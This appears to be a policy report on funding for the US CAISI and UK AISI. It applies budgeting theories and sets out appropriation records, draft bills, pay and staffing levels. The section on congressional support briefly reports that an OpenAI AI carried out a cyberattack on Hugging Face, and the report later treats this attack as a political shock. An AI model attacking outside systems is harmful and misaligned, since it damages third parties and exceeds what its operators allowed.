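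The three tested these rules on 56 non-defence agencies for fiscal years 1947 to 1963. They used the requests that reached Congress after the President's budget office had reviewed them, so b describes the agency and that office together. For most agencies, the figures from the best simple rule had a correlation above 0.9 with the real ones. The rules generally fitted Congress's decisions better than they fitted the requests. The values of a and b were stable for years and then shifted, often after a change of administration. Many shifts came early in Eisenhower's presidency.

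A correlation of 0.9 between one year's budget and the next is weak evidence about how budgets are decided. If a budget rises from $10 million to $50 million over 16 years, last year's figure will be a good guide to this year's, whatever happens in committee. John Wanat showed in 1974 that figures drawn at random within realistic limits give similarly high correlations. Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp had raised a different objection in 1973. They found that the Atomic Energy Commission's total budget moved smoothly while its individual programmes rose and fell sharply. CAISI is a small line within NIST, so its budget could behave more like one of those programmes than like an agency total.

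The rule is still useful for calculating how long a body would take to reach an expert's figure by ordinary growth. Suppose CAISI starts at $10 million, asks each year for 1.2 times its last appropriation and gets 90 per cent of what it asks for. Its budget grows by 8 per cent a year, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. It reaches $21.6 million after ten years and $46.6 million after twenty, and passes $84 million in the 28th year. These values of a and b are invented to illustrate the rule, so the result is not a forecast. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

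| Request as a multiple of last year (b) | Share granted (a) | Yearly change | Years from $10 million to $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | +4.5% | 49 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | +8% | 28 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | −4% | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | +35% | 8 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | +60% | 5 |

A body that asks for 20 per cent more every year can still shrink, as the third row shows. With inflation of 2.5 per cent a year, the cost of an $84 million programme also rises, and a budget growing by 8 per cent a year takes 41 years to cover it instead of 28.

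The starting figure also matters a great deal. A body that begins with $40 million and grows at the same 8 per cent passes $84 million in ten years. A new body has no base to defend or attack, so advocates can argue about the whole sum only when its founding budget is set. An expert who waits until the third or fourth year has to argue for an increase.

The expert's estimate does not appear in either equation. It can affect the budget only if someone inside the process includes it in the request or the appropriation. Suppose the agency still asks for 1.2 times last year's budget, but adds a tenth of the gap between last year's budget and the expert's $84 million, and Congress still grants 90 per cent of the request. The first appropriation then rises from $10 million to about $17.5 million, and the budget passes $84 million in 11 years. Adding even a tenth of the gap has a large effect at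 first because the gap starts at more than seven times the base.

Budgets in Britain and the EU cover several years, so budget decisions are further apart. If the same logic applies there, a body should see few changes between reviews, and advocates should concentrate on the review, because a failed bid can mean waiting years for another chance.

### Long stability and sudden jumps

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out a rival account, punctuated equilibrium, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public* (2014), a conference paper, explains it through two kinds of feedback. Most of the time, political and social forces damp down any large change, and policy looks stable. Occasionally something disrupts those forces, and changes reinforce one another until policy settles at a new level.

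A legislature can attend to only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to specialists, who mostly keep things as they are. Warnings accumulate without much effect. Then an accident, a scandal or a new way of describing the problem brings the subject before senior politicians, who respond to years of neglected information at once. In this account, governments do too little for a long time and then a great deal very quickly.

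The statistical evidence comes from pooling thousands of yearly budget changes into one distribution. That distribution has a tall, narrow peak of very small changes, with fewer moderate changes and more extreme ones than a normal distribution, or bell curve. If governments adjusted spending in proportion to a steady flow of varied information, the changes should roughly follow a normal distribution.

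Researchers measure this shape with kurtosis. They divide each change's distance from the average by the standard deviation, raise the result to the fourth power and average over all the changes. The fourth power makes extreme changes count for far more than moderate ones. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 programmes out of 100 grow by 3 per cent and the other two double, the kurtosis is about 48. In a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, a doubling would be seven standard deviations above the average and would happen less than once in five hundred billion observations.

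Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found this pattern in many Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. In most of the countries, increases were more punctuated than cuts. They described the distribution as a power law, in which the frequency of a change falls by a fixed proportion whenever its size doubles. That description is less secure, because power laws are usually identified from plots with logarithmic scales on both axes, which Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020) warn can mislead in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*. Jones was an author of both papers. The finding that there are too many extreme changes does not depend on the exact curve, and the 2014 conference paper judged it highly robust.

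In comparisons within the United States and several European countries, budget changes had higher kurtosis (more tiny and very large changes, fewer moderate ones) where institutions made decisions harder to reach. A budget passes through several bodies that can delay it, so pressure can build for years before spending changes. This suggests that expert requests to AI safety bodies are more likely to be delayed than to produce a modest yearly increase.

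How often the jumps occur depends on the threshold researchers use. *Explaining Punctuations* examined US federal spending from 1947 to 2009 and discussed a common definition, a rise of more than 20 per cent or a fall of more than 15 per cent in a year. The jumps were spread fairly evenly over the six decades, apart from a burst of increases in 2009 from the stimulus package after the financial crisis. So AI safety bodies do not need to wait for an exceptional era of reform. Over a decade, several parts of the federal budget will see such a jump, though the data cannot be used to predict which ones.

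A yearly threshold of 20 per cent can also miss growth that advisers want. Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion in fiscal 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003. The yearly increases were around 15 per cent, all below the threshold. Scientists and their allies got close to what they asked for. The new total then became the base for later budgets, which stayed nearly flat for years and lost much of their buying power to inflation.

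Percentages can exaggerate what is at stake for a very small body. Going from CAISI's $10 million to the institute's $84 million would be a 740 per cent increase, but the extra $74 million is about 0.09 per cent of the $82.6 billion that CAISI's appropriations subcommittee distributed in fiscal 2026. A single committed member could find that sum more easily than the percentage suggests. Most of the evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes from much broader categories of spending, where an increase of that proportion would need national attention.

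If Congress granted the President's $28 million request in full and growth then returned to 8 per cent a year, CAISI's budget would pass $84 million 15 years later, about 12 years earlier than with ordinary growth alone. CAISI would need a second large increase to reach that sum soon.

The theory's main weakness is that it does not predict when a jump will happen. Almost any budget that stays flat and then rises sharply seems to confirm it in hindsight, and one body's budget history is far too short for a kurtosis test. The theory does imply that experts should prepare proposals early, which is close to John Kingdon's argument in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Proposals often exist before politicians take up the problem they address, and those that are ready have an advantage when attention arrives. An estimate that a government ignores in June may set the figure in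 October if something alarming happens in September. Without a worked estimate, ministers are likely to pick a round number.

### How often governments act on advice

Budget statistics show how money moves, but not what experts requested. Studies that count recommendations cover those requests, and the most careful British one is Meg Russell and Meghan Benton's *Selective Influence* (2011). It examines seven House of Commons select committees, the cross-party groups of members that scrutinise government, from 1997 to 2010. Russell and Benton classified recommendations by how large a change each sought, coded the government's written replies and then looked for evidence of what the government did. They also interviewed people on both sides.

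The government accepted about 40 per cent of the recommendations and implemented a similar share. The two groups overlapped only in part, because ministers let some accepted proposals lapse and later adopted some they had rejected. Recommendations for small changes succeeded more often than those for large ones, though about a third of the recommendations for significant changes still succeeded. In an older study, Hawes (1993) found that governments accepted 60 per cent of committee recommendations on environmental policy, and warned that a committee's influence can be indirect and slow.

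The American figures are higher. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and tracks whether its recommendations are implemented. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 gives an implementation rate of 77 per cent, below the target of 80, even though GAO had just lengthened the period over which it measures the rate from four years to five. GAO said it made the change because problems now often involve several agencies and take longer to fix. GAO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) separately counts 2,049 recommendations and matters for Congress from 2011 to 2025. By March 2025, Congress and agencies had fully addressed 71 per cent of them and partly addressed another 6 per cent.

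Select committees often want the government to change a policy it has chosen, while GAO mostly recommends better management of existing programmes, so these numbers do not show that American officials take advice twice as readily as British ones. GAO also follows up at least once a year, and in fiscal 2025 it sent 31 letters to the heads of departments and agencies about its most important unfinished recommendations. A think tank that publishes a staffing figure has to do this follow-up itself.

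A bigger reason not to apply the 77 per cent to requests for money is that much of GAO's work aims at savings. GAO claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal 2025, and the 2025 annual report puts the cumulative benefit of its recommendations at about $725 billion. Finance ministries, as guardians of the budget, have good reason to welcome advice that saves money, but an adviser who wants $74 million more for CAISI is asking them to spend it.

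Recommendations that cost money probably fare worse, because they need approval from the finance ministry as well as the department concerned. This is hard to establish, since the headline rates from GAO and from Russell and Benton combine costly and cheap proposals. The nearest evidence is Russell and Benton's finding that larger changes succeed less often. Larger changes tend to cost more, although a bold legal reform can be cheap and a minor change to a benefit can cost billions. If expensive advice does fare worse, the success rate for large funding requests should be below the one third that Russell and Benton found for significant changes in general, but no count of recommendations establishes how far below.

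All these rates also overstate the influence of the advice, because governments would have made some of the changes counted in the 40 and 77 per cent without a report. Committees may recommend what a minister is about to do anyway, and GAO staff discuss their findings with agencies before publishing them.

The difference between "accepted" and "done" matters especially for staffing. A department that accepts a recommendation to publish a document can publish it the next week, but one that accepts a recommendation to hire 100 evaluators still has to secure the funding and hire them. Suppose that a government accepts 40 out of 100 requests for staff and funds three quarters of those, and that the bodies then fill three quarters of the funded posts. The success rate would be 40 per cent measured by government replies, 30 per cent by funding and about 22 per cent by filled posts. The funding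 and hiring rates are invented, but each further stage can only lower the result unless the government also revives requests it had turned down.

### What the AI record can test

The theories disagree enough for the records of CAISI, AISI and the AI Office to favour some over others, even with only a few years of data. A simple measure makes the comparison easier:

share of the gap closed = (new budget − base) ÷ (expert estimate − base)

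Growth of 8 per cent on a base of $10 million closes about 1 per cent of the gap to an estimate of $84 million in a year. The President's request of $28 million would close 24 per cent if Congress granted it in full. Wildavsky's account predicts results near 1 per cent in most years, with budgets that follow the previous year's funding much more closely than any published estimate. It would be evidence against his account if a body's budget moved most of the way to an expert's figure in one ordinary year, with no crisis and no change of government.

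Punctuated equilibrium predicts that most of the money will come in one or two large increases, soon after events that alarm senior politicians, and that budgets will then settle at the new level. The date of an expert report should matter much less than the date of the nearest incident. If budgets instead rose steadily by 20 or 30 per cent a year as models improved, governments would be responding in proportion to the problem, which the theory predicts they rarely do.

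Niskanen's argument is harder to test, because nearly everyone expects a public body to ask for more. A body that turned down money, or asked for higher salary limits instead of more posts, would fit Dunleavy's argument better. If funders do rely on the bureau for cost information, a detailed outside estimate should change the amount they grant, probably by moving it closer to one of the smaller options priced in the estimate.

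The studies of recommendations suggest that governments will endorse more requests than they fund, and fund more posts than AI safety bodies fill. Cheap items, such as a new title, an advisory panel or a reporting duty, will probably come first. Staff and compute will probably arrive more slowly than the announcements.

The oldest argument for outside help is that experts can make a small body bigger by showing what its job costs. Evidence from budgeting suggests this will work best before the body has an established budget or just after a shock. Researchers could check whether it ever works in between by examining decades of budgets from the International Atomic Energy Agency and other older safety bodies.

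## Budget records: the United States centre for AI testing

CAISI received $10 million in each of its first three fiscal years, 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its 2027 budget was still undecided in early December 2026. NIST, the centre's parent agency, also does other AI research, and figures for that work are easy to mistake for CAISI's, so the table below names the body each amount is for. A dash means the table lists no request for that year.

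| Fiscal year | Outside groups asked for | The President requested | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | Nothing for the centre, which did not yet exist | $10 million for CAISI |
| 2025 | — | $47.7 million for AI work at NIST | No decision on the request; $10 million for CAISI at the 2024 rate |
| 2026 | More money for NIST | A cut of $100 million to $150 million in NIST's research | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI |
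| 2027 | "Full resourcing" of NIST's AI work; $84 million for CAISI | $27 million for CAISI, within $73 million for NIST's AI work | House bill: $725 million for NIST's research. Senate draft: $1.1 billion for all of NIST. No law by 4 December |

Congress chose the centre's budget in only two of the three years, so the identical sums do not show three refusals. In 2024 it set the founding budget. For 2025 the Biden administration requested $47.7 million for AI work at NIST, but Congress never passed the regular spending bills. It instead extended the 2024 rate to the end of the fiscal year without deciding on the request. NIST's later accounts list $51 million for all its AI work in 2025, more than the request, so the $47.7 million probably covered only new or expanded work.

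Congress decided on funding in January 2026, and its wording favoured NIST's wider AI programme over CAISI. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the 2026 law, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and CAISI "up to" $10 million. Under those instructions, NIST could give CAISI less than $10 million but had to give the wider programme at least $55 million. In NIST's accounts, the AI programme grew from $51 million to $56 million that year, and none of the increase went to CAISI.

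The same law raised NIST's total funding from $1.16 billion to $1.85 billion, an increase welcomed by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But $663 million of the new total was for projects that members of Congress had picked, many of them outside NIST. Without those projects, the total rose by about 2 per cent, and the account that pays for NIST's laboratories, including CAISI, fell from $857 million to $844 million.

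The usual estimate of $15 million for CAISI in 2026 includes half of its $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. NIST's accounts show a $4.3 million transfer in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund. This was probably the first instalment of the loan. The accounts show no such transfer for 2026, perhaps because NIST prepared them before the money moved, so the $15 million is approximate.

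### What the President requested for 2027

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for $27 million for CAISI, an increase of $16 million over the existing $11 million. NIST's June presentation, by Gates and Szakal, gives the total as $28 million. The submission does not explain why the existing sum is $11 million when Congress had provided at most $10 million. Inflation can't account for the difference, since NIST's inflation adjustment for its whole AI programme is under 2 per cent.

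Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models and $5 million for research and published evaluations. The new money is the only programme increase in the submission, which would otherwise cut NIST's funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

NIST also breaks the increase down by type of spending, which gives a rare official check on the think tanks' cost models.

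| What the extra $16 million buys | $ million |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for 34 new posts | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services, from companies and other agencies | 2.7 |
| Equipment and its maintenance | 2.2 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | 1.9 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Supplies, travel and other items | 0.4 |

The total comes to about $472,000 per post, close to the $454,000 implied by the Institute for Progress's model. This gives the model some support, but the two figures are not fully independent, because the institute took its overhead multiplier from an earlier NIST submission. The two differ more on pay. NIST plans an average salary of about $146,000 and none above $169,279, while the institute assumes $195,200 and warns that senior researchers will cost more. If the institute is right about the job market, NIST will struggle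 to hire the 34 people it has budgeted for at those salaries.

The budget submission does not list compute separately. NIST could be paying for it under equipment, miscellaneous charges or contracts, so the submission does not show whether the institute's allowance of 8 per cent for compute is reasonable.

NIST does commit to an output. With the increase, it expects CAISI to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027, ten in 2028 and twelve a year from 2029. Without it, NIST expects four, four and five. The extra reports would cost about $4 million each in 2027 and $2.3 million each from 2029, if the increase continued at the same level. One evaluation costs less than this, because the money also pays for building tests and for work that CAISI doesn't publish. By May 2026, CAISI had claimed more than 40 completed evaluations. The number of published reports has also become a much weaker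 measure of CAISI's output since June, when the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

### A request stuck behind the Iran war

The House committee reported its spending bill on 15 May 2026. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's research, excluding members' local projects, which is nearly all the President requested for that account. On 12 November, the Senate committee's bill was still a draft prepared for markup (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). It would give NIST $1.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, which has no separate figure for CAISI.

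Neither total determines what CAISI would get. Appropriators usually settle sums this small in the reports that accompany their bills. For 2027, these are the House report on the *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Any figure in them is a bargaining position until the two chambers agree on a joint statement, as they did for 2026.

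Congress was not close to agreeing on spending for 2027 by December. President Trump signed a stopgap on 2 September that funded the government through 11 December. By 30 November the House had passed three of the twelve spending bills for 2027 and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. The main obstacle was the Democrats' push to bar the use of federal money for offensive operations against Iran, which was unrelated to AI. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was still calling the talks "a work in progress", as Henderson (2026) reported in *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits*.

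Another stopgap funding bill looked likely. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, so a different majority may make the final decision.

A stopgap funds a small agency at last year's rate unless Congress adds an exception for it, known as an anomaly. In November, the White House sent Congress a list of the anomalies it wanted. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions the Golden Dome missile defence programme, NASA's Artemis programme and a provision on hemp. CAISI is not among the examples in the press accounts. It may be in the full list, but the administration was not publicly presenting it as a priority.

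At $10 million a year, CAISI can spend about $2 million between 1 October and 11 December, or $5 million by 31 March if stopgap funding continues until then. If Congress then granted the full $27 million, the centre would have $22 million to spend in the remaining six months. NIST assumes in its staffing plan that the new posts will be vacant for a quarter of the year on average, so it counts 34 posts as 25 full-time equivalents. If hiring began in April, they could provide 17 at most.

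A budget official could reasonably ask whether NIST would manage to spend the money, since in 2025 it committed only $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI, and its 81 AI posts provided 67 full-time equivalents. But 2025 had a change of President and a federal hiring freeze, so it is weak evidence about normal years. NIST also carried over unspent funds and planned to commit $70 million to AI in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation.

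### Why one bill has $20 million and another $100 million

While the appropriators were considering the 2027 request, other members of Congress were trying to give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte also drafted the much broader Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI.

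The gap is mostly procedural. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the talks, described a House rule that stops an introduced bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling is $20 million. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) is a discussion draft that has not been introduced, so the rule does not yet apply to it. If it were introduced unchanged, the same ceiling would presumably apply.

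Obernolte considers $20 million too little even for the narrower bill. According to Roll Call, he called the sum "insufficient" at the committee's June meeting and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Transformer gives a slightly different account, in which the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. In both accounts, no vote took place. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also wanted a higher figure, but not one that would "undermine future progress on the bill".

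Obernolte also conceded that nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, but he expected to have a better idea by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire, for the same reason. A detailed estimate such as the Institute for Progress's $84 million ought to be most useful when a sympathetic legislator says in public that he lacks a number. A month later, Obernolte told the President's science adviser that the need would be "closer to $100 million a year".

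The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST, though not out of the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI developers. Some of the extra $80 million would pay for this added work, so the amounts in the two bills are not directly comparable.

Even the larger authorisation would provide no money. The smaller one could do some harm, because it authorises $20 million, which is $7 million less than the President requested for 2027. A member who wanted to trim the request could cite the new law as Congress's considered view of what CAISI needs, although Congress often appropriates more than it has authorised and the House regularly waives its rule against doing so.

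A third bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, is before the Senate. Four senators, two from each party, introduced it in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The bill would write CAISI into law and make it easier for the government to hire AI specialists. A Senate committee approved an earlier version in 2024, but it did not advance further.

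### Plenty of support, few figures

Hardly anyone in Washington publicly argues that CAISI's budget should stay at $10 million. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told Obernolte at a hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said it needed money to recruit talented people for temporary posts, since they could earn far more in industry. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had said in June that she would have supported the $100 million amendment.

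Kratsios had also backed a permanent CAISI in January, but then he wanted it to concentrate on standards, the work that NIST is "really good at", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July he was talking about testing and evaluating models. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) dates the July hearing to the 22nd, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The disclosure may have changed his emphasis, but the hearings also had different subjects, the AI Action Plan in January and research budgets in July.

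Outside groups have lobbied the appropriators directly. In 2025, two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies signed a letter led by ARI that supported more money for NIST. The following April, the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asked the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee and its commerce subcommittee for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI initiatives. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

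Requests for "full resourcing" or "more resources" are easy to agree to because they specify no amount. An appropriator could add $1 million to CAISI's budget and claim to have answered Kratsios. Such requests also let NIST decide which of its AI programmes benefits, and in 2026 the extra $5 million for AI did not go to CAISI. A request for a specific minimum sum for CAISI would be harder to satisfy with so little.

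### The bureau next door

The Bureau of Industry and Security, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and is funded through the same appropriations subcommittee. It enforces export controls, including those on the advanced chips that Chinese companies want for AI. The bureau had about $191 million in 2025. For 2026 the administration asked for another $122 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill* (2025). Congress raised the total to $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Majority, which gave the bureau a little over a third of the requested increase.

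The Senate draft for 2027 would give the neighbouring bureau $414 million, a rise of 76 per cent in one year. The extra $179 million is more than twice what the Institute for Progress budgeted for a fully equipped CAISI. The draft is not law, and the final figure could be much lower. But a subcommittee willing to consider an increase of that size for the bureau could also have provided CAISI's $16 million.

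The comparison is imperfect, since the bureau is far older and has legal powers. It can refuse an export licence and penalise a company that ships without one, so more staff means more enforcement. CAISI can only test what companies agree to show it. The bureau also has its own account in the spending law, while CAISI's allocation is set out in the accompanying statement. Increasing that allocation means raising NIST's total or taking the money from another laboratory.

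### Why CAISI stayed at $10 million

Appropriators usually cite tight budgets. In its statement on its 2027 bill, the Senate committee describes balancing competing priorities with "limited resources" and singles out the 2030 census, which needs far more money as it approaches. The President's request would cut the Commerce Department's overall budget by 12.4 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the request also more than doubles CAISI's money, and the 2026 law that held the centre to $10 million gave $663 million in NIST's budget to projects chosen by members of Congress. Fiscal limits explain why NIST's laboratories are short of money, but not a decision about $16 million in a bill worth around $80 billion.

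The bureau's success suggests that a national security argument helps. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* highlights its investment in efforts to counter "Communist China", a description that fits export controls. NIST made a similar argument for CAISI, promising in its submission to analyse Chinese models and secure American "dominance". This may have persuaded the President's budget office, which approved the first large increase after the centre's mandate had turned towards security. It had not persuaded Congress by January 2026, seven months after the mandate changed, when appropriators again gave the centre up to $10 million.

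Distrust of CAISI has so far restricted what the centre may do more than what it may spend. The Trump administration fired a new director and halted the centre's publications, and Transformer describes CAISI as sidelined in the main decisions on frontier models. But the administration also asked to expand CAISI in the same period, the spring of 2026. The centre got $10 million under President Biden, who founded it, and the same under President Trump. However, an official who expects the White House to ignore CAISI's findings has less reason to fight for its budget.

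The best evidence concerns constituencies, and comes from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST programme that helps small manufacturers through centres in every state. The 2026 law gave it $175 million. The President's 2027 request eliminates that funding, and the House bill restores all of it. If the programme closed, local companies would complain to their members of Congress. CAISI's supporters are think tanks, researchers and a few AI companies, and none of them can tell a member that a centre in the district will lose its staff. The AI companies also have other business with Congress, and more money for voluntary testing is unlikely to be their first priority.

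CAISI's funding seems most likely to have stayed flat because the centre lacks a constituency and sits deep inside another agency's budget. This explanation doesn't require anyone in Congress to oppose the centre. Nobody with power over the sum had a strong enough reason to change it, much as Wildavsky's account of the base would predict. But this conclusion rests on two real decisions, and the law for 2027 will be a better test. If Congress gives the Bureau of Industry and Security most of its $414 million and holds CAISI at $10 million, the security argument will look weak without a constituency or legal powers behind it. If both get large increases in the year of the Hugging Face attack, security and the shock of the attack will look more important, but their effects will be hard to separate.

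### What the budget documents leave out

NIST's accounts have a line for artificial intelligence but none for CAISI. The tables list 93 AI posts for 2026 without showing how many belong to the centre, so a reader cannot tell from them how many people test frontier models for the US government. The $11 million appears only in the text that justifies the increase.

NIST can also move money internally without a vote. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 70 per cent of the laboratory account is flexible and suggests shifting some of it to CAISI, whose work now overlaps with that of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. To bring CAISI's funding to $84 million in 2026, NIST would have had to move $74 million, or about 9 per cent of the account excluding members' projects. That would have been a noticeable loss for the other laboratories, particularly as the President wants to cut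 most of them in 2027. A shift of $2 million or $3 million would be easier and might never appear in a public table. The unexplained increase from $10 million to $11 million could be such a shift, or it could be rounding.

The Commerce Department also has a reserve, the Nonrecurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year for one-off needs. It could pay for a set of chips for CAISI but would be a poor way to pay permanent staff. The institute also supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a foundation to channel private and charitable money to parts of NIST. The federal budget would not record the foundation's spending, and if AI companies contributed, the centre would be taking help from the firms whose models it tests.

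Borrowed staff are the hardest to count. Another agency can lend CAISI an employee and keep paying the salary, an arrangement called a non-reimbursable detail, so even ten engineers borrowed this way would not change CAISI's $10 million budget. Universities and some non-profits can also lend people for a fixed term under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, with the salary split however the two sides agree. Other agencies can pay CAISI to run evaluations for them, and that income would not be part of its appropriation. The institute considers all of these arrangements too piecemeal to support even its limited $26 million version of the centre, but they could still make a large difference to a body this small.

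## Budget records: Britain's institute and those modelled on it

CAISI has had $10 million a year since it began. Britain's AISI started with £100 million, which the government announced before it decided that the institute's main job would be testing AI models for danger.

### £100 million for a different job

On 24 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Britain announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) describes a plan to develop models that would rival ChatGPT and give the country "sovereign" capabilities. The taskforce would also buy AI for public services and start its first pilots within six months, according to TechStory's *UK to build expert taskforce to adopt next generation of safe AI*.

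The taskforce's purpose changed within weeks. Sunak met the heads of the AI companies in May (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier he had warned in the Financial Times about a race towards "God-like AI". In its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised "vital AI safety research".

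Hogarth conceded that Britain could not compete with the companies at building models. "People are spending $100 million just on a single training run," he said in TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, whereas safety research was "much less capital-intensive". The taskforce's £100 million was therefore too little for building competitive models but generous for safety research. Ministers chose the sum with model-building in mind, so it is unlikely to reflect an estimate of what safety testing needs.

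The government called the £100 million "initial" and did not say how long it should last. A TIME article carried by DiscountMags converted it to $127 million and called it around ten times the budget of the US institute. But the US institute gets its $10 million every year, so if AISI spread its founding money over two years, its annual budget would be about six times as large.

### Advisers, backers and pay

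TIME reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science. He advised the prime minister and the technology secretary on the taskforce's development until it had a chair, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. In September 2023 the taskforce named an advisory board that included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

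Sunak was the main backer in government. His AI adviser, Henry de Zoete, led the work on the Bletchley Park summit and on setting up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. De Zoete left Downing Street in July 2024. He now runs AISI, so one of its first supporters is responsible for requesting its funding.

The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce*. Ministers modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and promised it the same "delegated authority". Delegated authority lets a body commit money or make appointments without seeking the usual approval each time.

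AISI describes its design as "like a startup in the government", but its researchers are civil servants, who are normally paid far less than people in the industry. To pay them more, AISI placed them outside the pay framework for government digital specialists and added a "technical talent allowance" to their ordinary salary, according to its job advertisements from about 2025. Total pay ranged from £65,000 (a base salary of £35,720 plus an allowance of £29,280) to £145,000 (£68,770 plus £76,230). At the top of the scale, the allowance was more than half of the total.

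At $1.35 to the pound, £145,000 is about $196,000, almost exactly the GS-15 maximum on which the Institute for Progress based its estimate for CAISI. Britain needed a special exemption to match what the US government can pay a senior specialist under its ordinary rules. Neither country can match the AI companies, which pay leading researchers up to several million dollars a year, according to TIME's profile of Hogarth. Jade Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI for the institute in October 2023, according to *Jade Leung* (Perrigo, 2024).

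Higher pay would cost little compared with AISI's budget. If the institute had 150 technical staff and paid them all the maximum, their salaries would come to about £22 million before pensions and payroll taxes, a third of its 2025/26 budget. Paying each of them £30,000 more would add £4.5 million. If the Treasury wants to improve the institute without making it much larger, it could start by raising the pay limit.

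The number of technical staff has grown steadily. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, according to the taskforce's first progress report. AISI had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than a hundred by October 2026. That is a net gain of two to three a month in both periods, though the pace may have been faster because the last two figures are minimums.

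### How £240 million became a cut

In June 2025 the government announced £240 million for AISI in its Spending Review, as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT's yearly figures showed in October that this meant £60 million a year for four years, a decrease from £66 million in 2025/26 rather than the large expansion the total had suggested.

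AISI's budget was therefore due to fall by 9 per cent in cash terms in 2026/27 and then stay flat while prices rose. The table uses an assumed inflation rate of 2.5 per cent a year.

| Financial year | Planned budget (£ million) | In 2025/26 prices (£ million) | Change from 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | — |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.5 | −11% |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.1 | −13% |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 55.7 | −16% |
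| 2029/30 | 60 | 54.4 | −18% |

AISI's annual budget falls by 16 per cent in real terms from 2025/26 to 2029/30 if inflation is 2 per cent, and by 19 per cent if it is 3 per cent. AISI's staff and compute costs may well rise faster than general inflation. If they rose by 5 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy a quarter less than £66 million did in 2025/26. To keep the 2025/26 budget level in real terms at 2.5 per cent inflation, the government would have had to provide £281 million over the four years to 2029/30 instead of £240 million.

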